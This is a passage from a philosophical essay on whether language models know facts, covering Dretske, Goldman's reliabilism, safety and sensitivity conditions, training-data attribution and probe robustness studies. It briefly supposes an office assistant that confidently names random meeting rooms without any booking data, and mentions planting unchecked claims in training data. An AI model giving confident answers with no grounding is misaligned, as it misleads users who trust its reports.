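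An answer can depend on a stored trace of the right person without depending on the right fact. If texts about Angeli mostly mention Italian churches, the model might call him Italian for that reason, and it would also have called a Swiss painter Italian if he had spent his career in Rome. To rule this out, a researcher would have to vary the question as well as the name, and check whether the model can distinguish where a painter worked from where he came from.

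This also casts some doubt on the examples of exact recall that Saynova and colleagues collected. They required each example to have a fairly popular subject, because models are more likely to have stored facts about them. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on associations were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular. Some correct answers about popular subjects probably come from the same loose associations and happen to be right.

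### Which texts influenced the answer?

Interventions on activations show how a trained model produces an answer, but not which training texts gave it the weights to do so. Researchers use training-data attribution to identify those texts. They could test a text's influence by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the answers, but this takes far too much computation for a large model, so they usually estimate the result from gradients. A text's gradient describes how small changes to each weight would affect the model's prediction of that text. If a text and an answer have gradients that point in similar directions, training on the text probably made the answer more likely.

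Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a version of this method called TrackStar. It scores a text m for an answer q as follows:

influence(m, q) = g(m) · g(q)

Here g is the gradient after it has been corrected in several ways, compressed, and scaled to length 1. The score is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Chang and colleagues applied the method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text, using 5,415 facts.

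Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a much older search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25's top ten passages included one that states the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with only 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by only 0.83. The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that would most increase the model's chance of giving it.

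In one case, the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that TrackStar ranked highest is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and doesn't mention Shumye. Chang and colleagues suggest that such partial matches may reflect guesses based on statistical associations, for instance between names and nationalities. We would expect to find similar partial matches for Angeli if the model relied on his name.

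Still, we can't conclude that texts stating the fact made no difference. One more step of training on a text shows what that text would add now, which may be very little if the model already learned the fact from it. Chang and colleagues suspect something like this happens with very common facts. They also found that as models grew larger and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact.

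Estimates of influence are still uncertain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 traces facts better than gradient-based methods in some comparisons and worse in others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove texts or give them more weight. The paper also rewrites influential model responses used in later training and follows the effects through training. The same approach would suit the experiment in which Angeli becomes Austrian, although that experiment changes a fact in pretraining texts.

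*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces internal parts of a model back to training texts and checks the result by changing those texts. If researchers could do this for a single fact, they could follow its influence from the text to the stored trace and then to the answer, which is the whole path that Dretske's definition requires inside the model.

### One cause behind many phrasings

A model might have learned "Giuseppe Angeli was an Italian painter" and "the painter Angeli, born in Italy" as two unrelated strings of words. Budding's argument helps to distinguish this from storing a fact. She applies an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense is more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but less than having the rule written down somewhere, as in a database. Davies set three conditions:

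- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Budding thinks that words clearly meet this condition.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern of meaning, a common mechanism must produce them. All the ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is should lead to "Paris" through the same part of the system.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that engages the common mechanism.

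Davies believed that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar for the same mechanism to process them. Language models give similar numerical representations to words with similar meanings.

Budding relies on the edits by Meng and colleagues as evidence of causal systematicity. When they changed the model's answer to one question about the Eiffel Tower, the change mostly carried over to rewordings of the question, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the change would not have carried over. Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, since some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated answers, and the same part of a network may serve several purposes.

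Causal systematicity is close to Dretske's example of the driver who stops for petrol, in which many different patterns of light have the same effect because of what they have in common. It gives researchers a practical way to test whether different inputs have the same effect for this reason. But it doesn't distinguish recall from the surname heuristic, because a model that classifies everyone with an Italian-sounding name as Italian may also use one mechanism for all of them. By Davies's conditions, such a model could have tacit knowledge of a rule about names, even though the rule has exceptions.

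We can still edit the mechanism to find out which pattern it follows. Suppose researchers change the mechanism behind the answer about Angeli so that the model calls him Austrian. If the model then answers "Austria" to every rewording of the question, but still calls other people with Italian names Italian, the mechanism is specific to him. If it also calls the others Austrian, the mechanism probably responds to the sound of their names.

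Davies's conditions don't require the stored fact to be true either. After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower may be just as systematic as before, though the tower isn't in Rome. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Dretske's definition also requires the mechanism to produce its answer because of information about the tower.

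### From one answer to the rest

Together, these methods can make a strong case about what produces a single answer. Suppose invented Italian names rarely lead the model to answer "Italy", an edit to what it has stored about Angeli changes only answers about him, and the model can distinguish where he worked from where he came from. We could then reasonably conclude that a stored trace of his nationality produces the answer. If the texts that left the trace carried the information, and the model has beliefs, it knows that he was Italian.

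The case is harder if the trace and the surname are each enough to produce "Italy". Blocking either one alone then leaves the answer unchanged, which might wrongly suggest that neither matters. Researchers could change the trace to "Austria" and see whether the answer follows the trace or the surname. But a strong enough edit might force the answer "Austria" even if the model had relied on the surname before the edit. And if both contribute, we still face the question Dretske left open about when information sustains a belief that something else would have produced anyway.

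We also learn little about the next person on the list from a result about Angeli. The same model may recall that Leonardo DiCaprio is American, despite his name, but infer an obscure footballer's nationality from the surname. Suppose it gives the right nationality for 95 out of 100 Italians, 60 by recall and 35 from the surname. At most 60 of these answers could be knowledge by Dretske's definition, and we can't tell which from the score.

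Researchers could estimate the proportion of answers that depends on recall by tracing a random sample of them. The estimate would apply only to that model and to people about as well known as those in the sample. *When the Text Is Silent* found that three models recognised nearly all the public figures it tested, so recall may account for most correct answers about celebrities. Many of the people users ask about are much more obscure, and a model is more likely to have to rely on their names alone.

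## Is a reliable model already a knowing one?

If a model gives the right nationality for 95 out of 100 Italians, most users won't care how many of those answers it recalled and how many it based on surnames. They may be right not to, according to process reliabilism, one of the most widely discussed theories in epistemology. On this theory, a belief has the justification that knowledge requires if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. If reliability is enough, a tester can find out what a model knows by marking its answers, without tracing what caused each one.

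### Goldman's move from causes to track records

In 1967 the philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a person knows a fact only if the fact is causally connected with the person's belief in it. He gave up this theory in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). The case that troubled him was Henry, who points out a real barn to his son as they drive through the country. Henry sees the barn clearly, and its presence causes his belief. But he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Most people who learn this no longer want to say that he knows it is a barn, though the causal connection is unchanged.

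Goldman concluded that a knower must be able to tell the actual situation apart from the relevant alternatives. Sam, who sees Judy in the street, knows that it is Judy if he can somehow distinguish her from her twin, Trudy, even if he can't say how. This is very close to Dretske's view of Jimmy and Johnny. Dretske's definition also agrees with Goldman about Henry if a fake barn is a relevant alternative, because the view from the road then doesn't rule out a fake. Neither philosopher had a rule for which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asked whether fakes would matter if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had stood there once, and left the question open.

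The break with Dretske came in *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979). Goldman asked what wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation have in common, and answered that they often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and he stated the requirement separately for two kinds of process:

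- A process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as perception, must yield mostly true beliefs.
- A process that does start from other beliefs, such as reasoning or memory, must yield mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true, and those starting beliefs must themselves be justified.

Goldman called the second requirement conditional reliability. He needed it because even a perfect memory can't turn a false belief into a true one. The concept fits language models, which may faithfully reproduce whatever training gave them. If a trainer plants claims from a list without checking it, the model's recall of them may be conditionally reliable, but that isn't enough for knowledge. According to Goldman, the whole history of a belief has to be sound, not just its last stage.

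It is less clear where that history begins for a model. Goldman counted only events inside a person's nervous system as part of the process, so justification depends on how well someone handles the stimulation they receive. If we treat training as something like a model's education, it belongs to the process, and badly chosen texts can make the process unreliable. If the process begins when a user types a question, the weights are just part of the equipment, and reliability depends only on the model's record of right and wrong answers.

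Goldman's theory also answers a question Dretske left open. When a stored trace and a surname are each enough to produce the answer "Italy", it is hard to say whether the information in the trace sustains the answer. Goldman counts a belief with several causal histories as justified as long as one of them is reliable throughout.

Goldman treated justification as necessary for knowledge, but accepted that a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge for the kind of reason Gettier had found. So on his account, a true belief from a reliable process isn't always knowledge. Anyone who says that a model knows something simply because it is reliable and right goes further than Goldman did.

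### Where the accounts disagree

The clearest disagreement arises when a process has an excellent record for a reason unrelated to information. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has no access to the room bookings. When someone asks where a meeting is, it picks a free room at random and names it confidently. Everyone goes there, so the meeting takes place there. The assistant's record is perfect, but only because its answers determine where the meetings happen. On Dretske's definition, it doesn't know where any meeting will be, since no information about the room caused its answer.

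Goldman considered a similar case, in which a benevolent demon makes people's wishes come true and so makes wishful thinking reliable. He wasn't sure what to say about it, but he thought one could accept that wishful thinking would then justify beliefs, require a process to be reliable where nobody is arranging the facts to suit it, or judge every process by how reliable it is in our own world. The second option would deal with the case of the office assistant by asking why the process is reliable, which brings reliabilism closer to Dretske's view.

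The accounts also differ on more ordinary cases. If nine in ten people with Italian-sounding surnames are Italian, a model that judges who is Italian by surname uses a fairly reliable process, but the surname doesn't carry the information that a person is Italian. Similarly, a ticket holder in Dretske's lottery who believes of every ticket that it will lose is using a reliable process without having the information that any particular ticket will lose. She will be right more often than people are when they trust their eyes, but she still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose.

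It is harder to show that the theories disagree in the opposite case, where an unreliable believer has the information. Dretske's gullible man sees the elephants in the garden with good eyesight, and seeing large animals in daylight is a reliable process, so a reliabilist can agree that he knows they are there. Goldman's theory conflicts with Dretske's here only if we describe the process that produced the man's belief as a general readiness to believe things.

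The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local from global reliability. A method is locally reliable if it gets the truth in situations closely linked to the one in question, and globally reliable if it does so across all or many of its uses. Dretske's condition is local, since it concerns the information one signal carries. Goldman's 1979 theory is global, and in a 1986 book he combined the two in his account of knowledge. Scores on tests of language models measure global reliability.

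### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul attributed to language models their own kind of knowledge, which they called instrumental knowledge. They defined it as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. The main ability is giving mostly true and relevant answers to a suitably wide range of prompts. They suggested that models do this by working out which task a text calls for, such as summarising or translating, and predicting the next word accordingly.

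Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, which people have when they use a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of real things and processes. For example, a person with worldly knowledge can draw on a sense of how objects move and fall to judge that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. A language model might give the same answer by comparing how often such phrases turn up in text. Yildirim and Paul think machine translation may already work without much worldly knowledge, because a system can learn how words in two languages correspond without representing what the words are about.

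Yildirim and Paul thought it plausible that, in most realistic settings, language models would acquire mainly instrumental knowledge, with only limited or partial worldly knowledge. They suggested that because a detailed world model takes a lot of computation, training may produce one only as far as common tasks require, and a rough picture is enough for most of them.

Instrumental knowledge resembles Goldman's theory with everything removed except the track record. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a model to have beliefs in the ordinary sense, so it avoids the dispute over whether models have any. But it also doesn't require the fact to have had anything to do with the answer, and a theory based on abilities could require that. Piccinini and Hetherington also treat knowing a fact as a kind of know-how, but for them that know-how includes the ability to ground a representation in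 the fact itself. The office assistant lacks that ability, no matter how often people find the meeting where it says.

Yildirim and Paul looked for evidence that models have more than instrumental knowledge. Their best example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on random games of Othello, a board game, until it could predict legal moves. Although nobody gave the model a board, a probe could accurately read the state of every square from its activations. When the researchers altered that internal state, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

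This experiment also fits Dretske's definition unusually well. Othello has fixed rules, so a complete list of moves determines the position. To a receiver that has learned the rules, the moves carry the information that a given square is black, with a probability of exactly 1 and hardly any need for channel conditions. The intervention shows that the internal state carrying this information helps produce the output. If such states are beliefs, there is a good case that the model knows where the pieces are.

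But Othello is a small world, and the model trained on more than a million examples of it. Yildirim and Paul found much weaker evidence for models trained on ordinary language. In one study, the similarities between colours in a model's internal representations correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive, although colours are simple to arrange and people often write about them. Writing in 2023, Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better.

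### Reliable at what?

How reliable a model is depends on which answers we count. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered about 29% of factual questions correctly. Suppose it also gets 90% of questions about capitals right and always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The process that produces "Paris" is then about 29%, 90% or 100% reliable, depending on whether we describe it as answering factual questions, naming capitals or naming the capital of France.

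How reliable a model seems depends on which wordings count as the same question. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they replaced the ball with a sphere and the box with a cube, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. GPT-4 seems to know about balls and boxes if only the original wording counts, but across both wordings it was right at most 12 times out of 20 (60%), which is little better than chance.

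Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman noticed it himself in 1979, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argued that it is fatal. Their example is Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, but only a type of process can be reliable or unreliable, and these events belong to endless types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is also recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because the window glass is solid, she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Conee and Feldman wrote that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" until its defenders say which type counts.

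They required any solution to be principled, so that nobody can choose the type case by case to get the verdict they want. They compared an unprincipled solution to explaining that a horse won its race because it was "the suitable type" of horse. A solution must also give plausible verdicts, and it can't tacitly rely on another standard, for instance by sorting beliefs into those with good evidence and those without.

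Everyday descriptions of processes don't meet these conditions. Goldman gave a brief and hasty look as an example of a less reliable process, but Conee and Feldman point out that a glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden, though not how many leaves it has. In the same way, "recalling a fact" covers both a model's answers about capitals and its answers about the birthdays of obscure people.

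Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be neutral about content, to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but still wouldn't justify anything. For language models, this also rules out "naming capitals" and pushes us back towards the 29%. A narrower process could still be neutral, such as giving an answer that stays the same under five different phrasings, but the surname shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues collected also passed that test.

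A more promising idea is to classify answers by the mechanism that produced them, since researchers can examine a model's mechanisms in more detail than a brain's. Recall and the surname shortcut would then be different processes, each with its own record of accuracy. Conee and Feldman objected to a similar proposal for people because science classifies any one event in many ways. Recognising a face is a visual process, an organic process and an electrochemical process. Answering a question about the painter Giuseppe Angeli might likewise be classified as retrieving a fact, retrieving a fact about a person, or retrieving a nationality from a particular part of the network. Looking at mechanisms rules out some bad classifications, such as grouping recall with guesswork, but still leaves more than one to choose from.

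Michael Bishop has argued that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, because anyone who reflects on whether a method is trustworthy has to decide how to describe the method. Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* that one version is specific to process reliabilism.

Dretske doesn't entirely avoid this problem either, even though his definition never mentions types of process. The memo that named Nancy raised the question of which signals make up a channel, which he eventually declined to answer. He also needed to decide which circumstances to hold fixed. But these choices affect whether a signal leaves open a specific possibility, such as that the employees are protecting Barbara, and people can investigate that possibility. It is much harder to see how anyone could investigate whether "naming capitals" or "answering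 factual questions" is the right description.

### What a user can rely on

Some philosophers apply reliabilism to the people who use computers, and say little about what the computers know. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek took this approach in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), calling it computational reliabilism. A large computer simulation involves more steps than anyone could check, so a scientist can't justify its result by going through the calculation. Durán and Formanek argued that she is still justified in trusting the result if the simulation is a reliable process. She can find out whether it is by testing the software, checking that small changes in the assumptions don't greatly change the result, looking at how earlier simulations of the same kind performed, and drawing on expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma later made a similar argument about medical AI, but added that a trustworthy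 result doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

This view doesn't require the simulation to know or believe anything. A thermometer lets its owner know the temperature without knowing it itself. In *LLMs don't know anything*, a short reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson say the same of language models. They argue that maps and abacuses are tools, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. A language model is also a tool, made to resemble someone who knows things.

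This is convincing as an argument about users, but it shows that models can't know anything only if a model never becomes the thing it models. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that models a chess player does play chess. Knowing may be like playing chess in this respect, and the comparison with maps doesn't settle whether it is.

Goddu and colleagues also object that prediction isn't understanding. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall in a regular sequence can predict the next colour without realising there is a traffic light outside. Dretske would require less for knowledge. If traffic lights keep to a fixed sequence, what the person has seen may well carry the information that green comes next, and she can know it without knowing why, just as a dog can know its owner is home without understanding how doors work.

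Whether a user can rely on an answer is therefore a separate question from whether the model knows it. A user may reasonably rely on a weather program that knows nothing. And if a model knows the capital of France but invents half of its book references in the same confident tone, a user with no independent knowledge of either subject has little reason to rely on it for capitals, because she can't tell which of its answers express knowledge.

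What caused a model's answers still affects how far a user can trust its record. Suppose the model that was right about 95 out of 100 Italians recalled 60 of them and inferred the rest from their surnames. If a sports journalist then asks it about 100 Argentine footballers with Italian surnames, and it again recalls 60 and calls the others Italian, its accuracy drops to 60%. The 95% score was accurate for the people in the test, but only someone who knew where the answers came from could have predicted that it wouldn't hold for the footballers.

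### Why not stop at reliability?

There is a good case that reliability is all we should ask for. As Suppes pointed out in his reply to Dretske, scientists have known since the 18th century that some measurement errors have no identifiable cause and can't be eliminated. Physicists learned to calculate with such errors, and they don't conclude that they know nothing. Dretske reaches a probability of 1 only by treating some small chances as 0, whereas a reliabilist can report that a method is right 99.9% of the time. Reliability also comes in degrees, which fits the way we talk. As Goldman observed, we are more willing to say that someone knows he saw a mountain goat if it was 30 yards away than if he glimpsed it in the distance.

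Reliability is also far easier to measure. A company can score a model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, while nobody has yet traced a single fact from the training texts to an answer. We don't require such a trace before saying that a colleague knows the capital of France, and if knowledge did require one, we could hardly ever say what a model knows.

Dretske could answer that difficulty in finding out whether something is knowledge doesn't change what knowledge is. He also had an objection to any threshold below 1, based on what happens when we combine probabilities. Suppose a model writes a short biography containing 20 facts, each from a process that is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole biography is right is:

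0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If 95% were enough for knowledge, the model could know each of the 20 facts and still combine them into a biography that is probably false. Goldman's theory makes this worse, because his rule for reasoning implies that belief in the whole biography is justified, although it has only a 36% chance of being right. The process is perfectly reliable given true starting beliefs, since combining true statements always gives a true statement, and each starting belief is justified.

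Dretske avoids the result because he requires a probability of 1, and 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. To get that probability, he relies on channel conditions that set some chances of error to 0. Those chances are often not quite 0, and enough of them would add up. Still, an engineer who treats a voltmeter's condition as fixed has some reason to expect it to stay that way, while nobody has a similar reason to treat a 5% error rate on biographies as 0.

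The lottery is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks reliability is enough for knowledge, because no threshold solves it. Even if the reliabilist requires 99.9999% reliability, a ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose can meet that standard if the lottery is large enough. A bigger lottery would meet a stricter threshold, which would also rule out eyesight, memory and every language model. Her belief has no connection with the draw, and a better record wouldn't supply one.

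A reliabilist can respond by requiring more than a good record, as Goldman did when he asked whether a person could distinguish the truth from the relevant alternatives. But then we can't determine what a model knows just by grading its answers. Henry's record with barns was excellent until he reached that district, and his answer there was also right. To find out whether he knew, we have to ask what he would have said if the barn had been a fake.

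## How do safety and sensitivity judge the same answers?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Epistemologists call this condition sensitivity, and Henry fails it because he would have taken a fake barn for a real one. Many philosophers have since preferred a rival condition, safety, on which a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong in believing it. The two conditions concern different hypothetical circumstances, and for a language model it is often unclear which ones matter.

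### Would you have believed it anyway?

Dretske defended a similar condition in "Conclusive Reasons" (1971), ten years before he published his information account. Adams, Barker and Clarke quote his definition in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*. To know that P, a person must believe P without doubt because of a conclusive reason, one that wouldn't hold unless P were true. The reason must be an experience she has or something she knows.

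As with Jimmy and his twin, whether a reason is conclusive depends on the circumstances. According to Adams (2005), in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge*, Dretske replaced conclusive reasons with information in his account of knowledge because of a case that Ray Martin published in 1975. Zack buys one ticket betting on Gumshoe in the first race and Tagalong in the second, which pays if either horse wins. He sees neither race, collects a payout and concludes that Gumshoe won. Gumshoe did win, and Tagalong lost. The payout looks like a conclusive reason because, given that Tagalong lost, there would have been no payout unless Gumshoe had won. Yet Zack doesn't know which horse won. On Dretske's later definition, the payout doesn't carry the information that Gumshoe won, because what Zack knows leaves open that either horse did. Adams thinks Dretske didn't need to change his account, because the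 relevant circumstances are those in which Zack bought the ticket, when neither horse had run.

Nozick applied the condition to the belief itself. By his definition, S knows that p by method M if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p by method M.
3. If p were false and S used M to find out whether p, S wouldn't believe that p by M.
4. If p were true and S used M to find out whether p, S would believe that p by M.

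Condition 3, sensitivity, mentions the method because of cases like the following. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because looking at him wouldn't have misled her. Condition 4 excludes people who could easily have missed the truth. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a dictator has died, then prints a false retraction the next day. Nozick held that someone who has read only the first report doesn't know that the dictator has died, because reading the retraction would have changed her mind.

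Sensitivity is weaker than Dretske's later definition in one way, because it depends only on the nearest situation in which p is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with a case from Goldman. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct temperature, 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she wouldn't have formed a belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, although the reading carries no information about her temperature.

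### Could you easily have been wrong?

Philosophers define safety in terms of nearby cases, or close possible worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone. There are three main versions:

- For Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if the person wouldn't hold it without its being true. It must be true in every nearby case in which she holds it on the same basis.
- For Duncan Pritchard, it must be true in most nearby cases in which she forms it in the same way, and in all the very close ones.
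- For Timothy Williamson, she must not be wrong in any similar case. This includes cases in which she believes something slightly different on similar grounds.

Sosa's version isn't equivalent to sensitivity, though it may look like sensitivity stated in reverse. Suppose Boris stays home from a party only to avoid Olga, who would go whether or not he did. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too.

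A lottery ticket holder correctly believes, because of the odds, that her ticket will lose. If it had been the winning ticket, she would have believed the same thing for the same reason, so her belief isn't sensitive. It is harder to say whether the belief is safe. Her ticket would have won if only a few balls had fallen differently, which suggests that a win is a nearby case and the belief is unsafe. But if such a tiny chance makes a case nearby, hardly any belief about the future is safe. Peter, for example, couldn't know that he will be living in Sydney next year, because he has a small chance of dying in a car accident before then.

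A defender of safety could count an outcome as nearby only if it has a high chance of happening. Peter's belief would then be safe, but so would the ticket holder's, and Adams, Barker and Clarke cite the lottery as a case of safe belief without knowledge. Small risks would also add up, as they did in the biography of 20 facts, so a person's belief in each fact could be safe even though their belief in all of them together is not.

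Williamson therefore separates safety from probability. He argues that someone who is safe from every possible gunman is safe from being shot, whereas many small risks of being shot can add up to a large one. He takes safety to mean the absence of risk in similar cases, but accepts that we can't decide which cases are similar enough without relying on our views about who knows what. This circularity may be acceptable in a description of knowledge, but it gives little help to someone trying to find out whether a model knows something.

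### Objections to safety, and a defence of tracking

Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, argued that a belief can be knowledge without being safe. Two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, work in the same small town, and each wears a perfect mask of the other's face. Frank sees a robber who looks like Nogood. Then the mask slips, and Frank sees that it is Gottit. He surely knows that the robber is Gottit. But he could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask instead and falsely believed that the robber was Gottit.

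The obvious reply is that seeing a mask slip is a different method from seeing a face. Baumann doubted that anyone can draw this distinction in a principled way. If we distinguish methods by how things look to Frank, he uses the same method in both cases, because he relies on a face that looks like Gottit's. If we distinguish them by who is there, we are excluding the other case because the belief is false in it, and by that rule every true belief is safe. The reply seems stronger than Baumann allows, because Frank can see the mask slip, and we can describe what he sees without saying who is underneath. But it works only if the slip helped convince him. If any face like Gottit's would have convinced Frank, Dretske's definition also gives us reason to doubt that he knows.

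Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, asked why anyone who wants the truth should care about safe beliefs. We want our beliefs to fit the facts, rather than to change the facts to fit our beliefs. Someone who believes that a member of her department owns a Ford could make sure her belief is true by buying one herself, but she wouldn't have discovered anything. The same problem affects the office assistant that names a free room at random. Everyone goes where it says, so its answers could hardly be false, which makes them safe. They aren't sensitive, because if a burst pipe had forced the meeting into another room, the assistant would still have named the first one. Piller concluded that we should want to get the right answer whatever it turns out to be, which is a kind of sensitivity, though not exactly Nozick's.

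Sensitivity also has a well-known problem. Nozick, like Dretske, had to reject closure, because someone can be sensitive to the fact that she has hands without being sensitive to the fact that she isn't a brain in a vat. Adams, Barker and Clarke try to keep closure by returning to Dretske's emphasis on reasons. In their example, Jimmy sees a zebra and infers that it isn't a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey. His reason is the fact that it is a zebra, which wouldn't be a fact if it were a zonkey. So he knows it isn't a zonkey, even though he couldn't tell the two apart by sight.

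This preserves closure too easily. Anything that follows from a known fact automatically meets the condition, so the condition no longer tests the step that people found doubtful. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France could infer, and so know, that its sources weren't wrong about this, even if it had no ability to detect a wrong source.

A case from Tristan Haze is closer to the problem of planted claims. A tax lawyer has long intended to tell his neighbour one truth about tax law along with five falsehoods, and the neighbour believes all six. Haze argued that the neighbour's belief in the true one meets the tracking conditions but isn't knowledge. Adams, Barker and Clarke reply that a man this deceitful would probably have made the same statement if it had been false, so the belief isn't sensitive. That is plausible for an ordinary liar, but if this lawyer would never have made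 the statement unless it were true, Dretske's condition on testimony allows the neighbour to learn from him, much as a model could learn the true claims that Slocum and colleagues planted alongside false ones.

### What counts as a nearby case for a model?

Suppose a model correctly recalls a woman's birthday from the one obituary that mentions it. At least four kinds of case could count as nearby:

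- **Another wording.** Someone asks "When should I send her a birthday card?" and the model invents a date.
- **Another sample.** The program runs the same prompt again. If the model gives the right date a probability of 0.7, three runs in ten produce something else.
- **Another training run.** The developers train the model on the same texts in a different order, and it doesn't store the date.
- **Another fact.** She was born a day later, her birth certificate and obituary give the later date, and so does the model.

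A trainer planted the year of the Roman bridge from an unchecked list. Because thousands of documents repeat this date, the model may give it in every wording, sample and training run. But it would have given the same date if the engineers had finished a year later. The birthday may show the opposite pattern, failing the first three tests and passing the last. Whether the bridge date or the birthday looks like knowledge depends on which cases we count.

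Sosa's and Williamson's versions of safety also differ on whether a lucky guess is safe, as when the model picks "Paris" at random from a dozen cities. On Sosa's version the guess is safe, because the capital couldn't easily have been elsewhere, so the model is right whenever it says "Paris". In another sample it says "Madrid", but Sosa's version doesn't count this error because the model then no longer believes that Paris is the capital. On Williamson's version the guess is not safe, because "Madrid" counts as an error in a similar case.

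Whether an answer counts as sensitive also depends on when we imagine the fact changing. If France had moved its capital last week, a model trained before then would still say "Paris", so its answer isn't sensitive to that change. Neither is the belief of anyone who learned the capital at school and hasn't seen the news. Philosophers usually keep as much of the past as possible when they imagine a fact being different, which favours late changes like this one. To test whether what people wrote about France explains the model's answer, we have to imagine that the capital was different before they wrote it.

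### What rewording shows

Trying another wording is much easier than trying another training run or another capital. *Hallucination-R1*, a 2026 paper on training models with reworded questions, cites several studies in which models' predictions changed when questions were reworded but kept their meaning. It notes that existing work mainly uses rewording to test whether predictions stay consistent.

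These tests bear on Nozick's condition 4, whether the model would still believe p if p were true, but not on condition 3, because they never make p false. A model that guesses from surnames or follows popular opinion can also give the same answer when a question is reworded. Conversely, someone who can recall a door code only at the keypad may still know it.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal signals of truth survive changes in wording. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score couldn't simply mean that a probe had seen only unaltered ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 for guessing). On simple statements in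 their original form, two kinds of probe and a method based on the model's own answers all scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Haller and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which uses the same penalty as pretraining:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P over the pieces of the statement)

The slope of the decline ranged from −0.07 for one of Google's smaller Gemma models to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Haller and colleagues tested. Translation lowered scores more than its perplexity would predict, while adding "not" did not affect one type of probe. When they kept only exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the scores were higher but fell about as steeply (−0.67, against −0.53 for all the questions).

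A model can thus answer correctly without having a stable internal signal. It is less clear that the model's knowledge is brittle, as Haller and colleagues claim in their title. Enough typos make any sentence hard to follow, and a model may have stored a fact even if it can't work out what the statement is about. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes to the statements are unnatural.

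More natural changes lower probes' scores less. For *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, with right and wrong answers, as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual chat. They trained probes in four models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, on the textbook versions. The probes' average score was 0.775 on new textbook items and 0.095 lower on the other styles. In a separate test, probes lost only 0.031 on medical specialties left out of their training.

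Questions from two other exam collections lowered the scores more, by 0.12 and 0.21. Format doesn't explain the larger drop, since rewriting 100 of those questions in the first collection's style barely changed the score, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how exam writers composed the wrong answers. If they are right, the probes were partly detecting what a wrong answer looks like in one exam rather than whether an answer is true, even though the signal survived rewording fairly well.

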